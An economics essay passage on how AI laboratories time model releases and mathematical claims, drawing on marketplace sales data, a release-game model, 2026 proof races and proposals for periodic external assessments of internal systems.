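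Those figures are old for this field, but laboratories have continued to hold back stronger systems. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Wright (2026) reports in *The Fight Over OpenAI's Math Breakthrough* that the company credited an unreleased system "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". Rivals can thus learn something about an unreleased product from a mathematical claim.

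Rumours can greatly overstate a laboratory's hidden progress. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, people speculated online over the Thanksgiving weekend of 2026 that Anthropic had found a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break much of the world's encryption. That Monday, the company instead announced an attack on one little-used encryption algorithm, which would need a quantum computer with more quantum bits than there are atoms in the known universe.

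### How often laboratories would release if nothing were hidden

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) analyses a release race in which each laboratory sees the other's progress. This race can serve as a benchmark for one in which progress is hidden. The analysis is based on weekly sales at OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch between AI suppliers. The data cover 358 versions of AI systems from 41 companies between February 2024 and October 2026.

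A frontier version (one in the top tenth for capability at release) loses half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and 96% within a year. Newer versions from rivals take about four fifths of the lost share. These rates apply to buyers who can switch easily, and large companies with long contracts probably switch more slowly.

In the demand estimates, an advantage of one standard deviation in capability multiplies a version's sales relative to the alternatives by e^2.74, or about fifteen. Suppose a laboratory has 27% of the market and its rivals are equally capable. If it moves 0.3 standard deviations ahead, which is about three and a half months of progress at the frontier, its relative sales rise by a factor of 2.3 and its share rises to 46%. If it falls equally far behind, its share drops to 14%. The laboratory gains 19 points by getting ahead and loses 13 by falling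 behind, so it would rather alternate between leading and trailing than always stay level.

The release game has two equal laboratories and a research frontier that advances steadily for both. Each month, each laboratory either pays a fixed cost to release a version at the frontier or lets its current version age. The cost determines how often they release:

| Cost of a release, as a share of the market's annual revenue | Releases per laboratory per year | Median wait after the rival's release | Changes of leader per year |
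|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 6 | 1 month | 12 |
| 0.6% to 0.8% | 4 | 2 months | 8 |
| 1% to 3% | No stable pattern | | |
| 4% | 1.5 | 6 months | 3 |
| 6% | 1.2 | 5 months | 2.4 |

The two laboratories never release in the same month. Between 1% and 3%, each laboratory's best plan keeps changing the other's, so the calculation never converges. The leading companies in the data release four to six times a year, which matches the rate in the table for the cheapest releases.

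The cost of a release includes evaluation and safety work, so the table also suggests the effect of expensive mandatory tests. A laboratory that releases four times a year sells a version that averages about six weeks behind its own research. At 1.5 releases a year, the average gap is four months. Tests that apply only at release could therefore leave the public and rivals further behind what laboratories have internally.

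Zhang and colleagues also find that a planner who counted buyers' gains as well as profits would release more often than the two laboratories do, at every cost they tried. This result does not settle whether real releases come too slowly, because nothing in the game can go wrong after a release.

### Preemption, reaction or a common calendar

Real releases follow each other more closely than the game predicts. Anthropic had the largest revenue on the marketplace in 106 of 116 weeks, and its median frontier release came one week after a rival's. But that one-week gap is measured from the most recent release by any rival, whereas the game has only one rival.

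Of the 30 frontier versions in those data, 8 were Anthropic's and 22 came from other companies. By a rough calculation, if the 22 had appeared at random over 116 weeks, the latest one would typically have been three to four weeks old on any given date. Eight releases at unrelated dates would have a median gap of a week or less about 8% of the time. The bunching is probably real, but eight releases is a small sample, and some of the bunching may only reflect busy periods in the industry.

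A laboratory that feared an imminent rival release would try to preempt it by releasing just before, perhaps after cutting its tests short. The one-week figure cannot reveal this because it is based only on what happened before each release. Detecting preemption would also require the time until the next rival release and some record of how long each version spent in testing.

Zhang and colleagues interpret the figure as the leader's response to its rivals. Training and testing a frontier system takes more than a week, so a laboratory that responds this fast must have had one nearly ready, as METR's evidence on internal systems suggests. It also loses little by releasing second, because only about a third of the eventual shift to a new version takes place within three weeks, and most buyers are still undecided when the response arrives. A laboratory with a system in reserve can therefore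 keep improving it until a rival releases one.

A shared calendar could produce the same pattern even if laboratories did not react to each other. They buy new generations of chips at about the same time, and they tend to avoid launching during holidays.

Direct evidence shows that laboratories sometimes react to rivals. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap and capable reasoning system, in January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that "we will pull up some releases". He was responding to a public system rather than to the possibility of an unseen one.

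Releases on the same day are harder to interpret. Anthropic and OpenAI both released new systems on 5 August 2025, and again on 5 February 2026. A launch takes more than a day to prepare, so both companies must have been almost ready, but either could have heard of the other's plans and then chosen when to release.

### Claims to mathematical results

On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental system had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. That score was enough for a gold medal. Three former medallists had graded the answers for the company. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later, after the Olympiad's own graders had certified it.

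Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said his company had waited because the organisers had asked laboratories to let experts verify the results and let the students celebrate first. Noam Brown of OpenAI said an organiser had asked his team only to wait until the closing ceremony, which it did. The two claims came close together because of the contest's date, so their order is more informative than their closeness. OpenAI made its claim first, without the official grading that Google DeepMind waited for.

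By late 2026 the laboratories were competing over open research problems, with no contest to set the date. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that on 26 October OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their systems had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 27-year-old conjecture about how hard certain problems are for computers.

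Four weeks later, on 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI posted proofs of the same theorem about four hours apart, with Anthropic first, according to 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*. The theorem, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979, is that two classes of calculation, VP and VNP, are different. This means no short sequence of additions and multiplications can compute certain quantities, such as the permanent of a large square table of numbers. Many researchers saw the conjecture as a step towards the more famous problem of P versus NP.

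The proofs themselves give some evidence of who knew what. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, finds that the techniques look similar but the results differ in strength. For a table with n rows, Anthropic showed that the number of operations grows at least as fast as

exp[c(log n)^(4/3)],

where c is some positive constant. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3, which is weaker. Had OpenAI built its proof from Anthropic's paper, it would presumably have reached the stronger bound. It therefore very likely had its own proof, or most of one, before Anthropic published.

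These accounts do not show when either company finished its proof or whether it knew of the other's. After the October announcements, each at least knew that the other had a system capable of such work. OpenAI's quick publication looks like a reaction, although both companies may have wanted to publish before Thanksgiving.

A runner-up in mathematics has a particular reason to react within hours. Anyone can learn from a published proof, so a second proof looks less independent the later it appears. Quanta Magazine reported the November results together as "dual proofs", but might not have if OpenAI had waited until spring.

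Laboratories also have much less to gain by letting a proof mature before they publish, because they can now be certain of it without weeks of checking by people. 张 notes that Anthropic published before any mathematician had checked its whole proof. In earlier races this would have been a sign of haste, but both companies also supplied proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Aaronson considers this well beyond what a journal would normally demand.

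However, computer checking doesn't explain a proof. On 11 September 2026, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to the competition in a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but argued that using famous problems as a benchmark harms mathematics because solving them is only a proxy for understanding.

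In the theory's terms, the laboratory's payoff peaks soon after the computer check, while mathematicians would benefit from more time spent explaining the proof. Removing the rival would not resolve this conflict, since a laboratory with no competitors would also stop when its own payoff peaked. However, people can explain a proof after it is public, so an early claim does lasting harm only if it removes the credit that would have persuaded someone to explain it.

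Shared tools also weaken the assumption that competitors' breakthroughs are independent. In *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem*, Hall describes how a doctoral student at MIT and two University of California cryptographers used the same AI system, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, in different ways and arrived at proofs for the same problem.

Suppose a laboratory thinks there is a 10% chance that current AI makes a problem easy. Its rival would solve the problem at a rate of ten a year if it is easy, and one in ten years if it is not. At first the laboratory expects its rival's rate to be about 1.1 a year. If its own system then succeeds almost at once, it should raise the chance that the problem is easy to 92% and its rival's expected rate to about 9 a year, which gives it a strong reason to hurry.

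### Where the theory's assumptions fail

In most of the theory, the first claim ends the race, but AI laboratories release again within months, and rivals learn from each release how good a competitor has become. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's race, a competitor's threshold falls slowly during long silences, and frequent releases leave less time for this to happen. Repetition might also allow a custom of careful release to survive, because laboratories can respond to a hasty rival in the next round.

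Because laboratories release new versions repeatedly, waiting also costs them revenue. A version that is ready in March but released in April loses a month of sales, because newer systems make it obsolete on the same date either way. If its share of revenue decays by about 6% a week, as Zhang and colleagues estimate, the first month accounts for 23% of its lifetime revenue in a market of constant size. If the market grows as fast as OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues have, the first month accounts for 13% to 16%. This rough calculation ignores the slow start after a launch, but it suggests that laboratories would be under strong pressure to release even if they knew exactly what their rivals had.

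A laboratory that releases second also gains something, and it faces several rivals at once. The 22 rival frontier releases in 116 weeks amount to about ten a year. In Bobtcheff and colleagues' worked example, a competitor facing ten claims a year would let its work mature for about five weeks if the first claimant took everything. If the loser received half as much as the winner, the delay would be ten weeks, and if the loser received 90% as much, about eleven months. The example was built for research papers, so these numbers do not forecast AI laboratories' delays, but they show that the loser's payoff can matter more than the number of rivals.

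For AI systems, that payoff depends on how late the loser is. A laboratory that releases a week after its rival keeps most of its buyers, while one that stays three and a half months behind loses about half its market share. Being first by a small margin is worth little, so the extreme unravelling in which competitors claim almost worthless work is unlikely. The milder prediction, that more rivals or faster ones leave less time for work to mature, still holds. The comparisons between secrecy and openness are less certain, because economists have worked out most of them for only two competitors.

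A laboratory can also use a system without releasing it. METR's *june 2026 progress report* (2026) found that AI agents were doing significant engineering work inside AI companies. This makes a laboratory's silence harder to interpret, because the laboratory may be getting ahead rather than struggling.

Internal use delays release only if release would reduce the benefits of that use. This can happen if serving customers takes computing power away from research, or if rivals learn from the public version. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's race, such a benefit acts like a negative research cost. With the numbers used earlier for the battery makers, a benefit of 0.5 a year raises the starting threshold from 10 to 15 and the limiting threshold from 0.91 to 1.36, so competitors wait longer throughout.

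Internal use may also speed up research. If both competitors improve twice as fast, the starting threshold doubles to 20, but the limiting threshold rises only to 0.95. Faster research therefore raises their standards substantially while each thinks the other is far from claiming, but very little once each suspects that the other is close.

Laboratories also sometimes release a system in stages. Before the public release of Claude Mythos Preview, Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, cite this example in support of giving defenders access to a new system before attackers can get it. They point out that the laboratories' safety frameworks determine whether to release a system but not when. In their model, a laboratory chooses the length of the defenders' head start by weighing the protection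 it provides against the disadvantages of delay.

The model contains only one laboratory, so competition can affect the result only by changing that cost. If a rival might release a similar system at any time, the cost rises and the best head start for the laboratory gets shorter. A rival's release could also give attackers the same abilities and end the protection early. Limited access lets a laboratory show publicly that it was first, so it should reduce the fear of losing credit more than the fear of losing customers.

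### Deciding how much progress to show

A laboratory that wants its rivals to slow down has to consider what they already believe about its progress. If they overestimate it, as happened with the Thanksgiving rumours, evidence of its true position may calm them. If they underestimate it, such evidence will probably make them hurry, as R1 did with OpenAI. Laboratories also want to impress customers and investors, which gives them more reason to publicise strength than weakness, so their voluntary announcements will tend to alarm rivals.

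A regulator can have an outside body examine laboratories' internal systems without opening them to competitors, as METR's work with four companies shows. METR considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising than the current practice of assessing each system at its public release. The theory gives another reason to prefer periodic assessments, because they can cover a system while the laboratory is still working on it. An assessment at release delays a system that is ready to sell, when a month's delay may cost a seventh of its lifetime revenue.

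METR carried out a second exercise between August and October 2026, and its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes producing such evidence and sharing it with developers. It is harder to decide what the public version should contain. A combined estimate for all the companies would correct exaggerated rumours without showing which laboratory was about to release a system. But it could still make everyone hurry if it showed that the leading internal systems were further ahead than people thought.

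Agreements to slow down need more openness than this, because each laboratory needs some assurance that its rivals are not secretly training ahead. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several other American AI companies soon voiced support. In their example with a 15% annual disaster rate, restraint can still be sustained with a lag of 1.2 years, well above the gap of roughly two to six months calculated from METR's estimates. Nobody knows the real rate, and restraint is harder to sustain if it is below 15%.

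For mathematical results, a journal or mathematical society could separate priority from publication more simply by accepting sealed, dated deposits, as the Protein Data Bank does for protein structures. A laboratory would secure its priority on the day its proof passed the computer check and could then take time to explain it. The danger, as with the journal submissions that Bobtcheff and colleagues studied, is that publication could come later than it does now, while other people keep working on a problem that somebody has already solved. A limit of a few weeks, instead of the Protein Data Bank's year, would leave time to write an explanation and waste less of other people's work.
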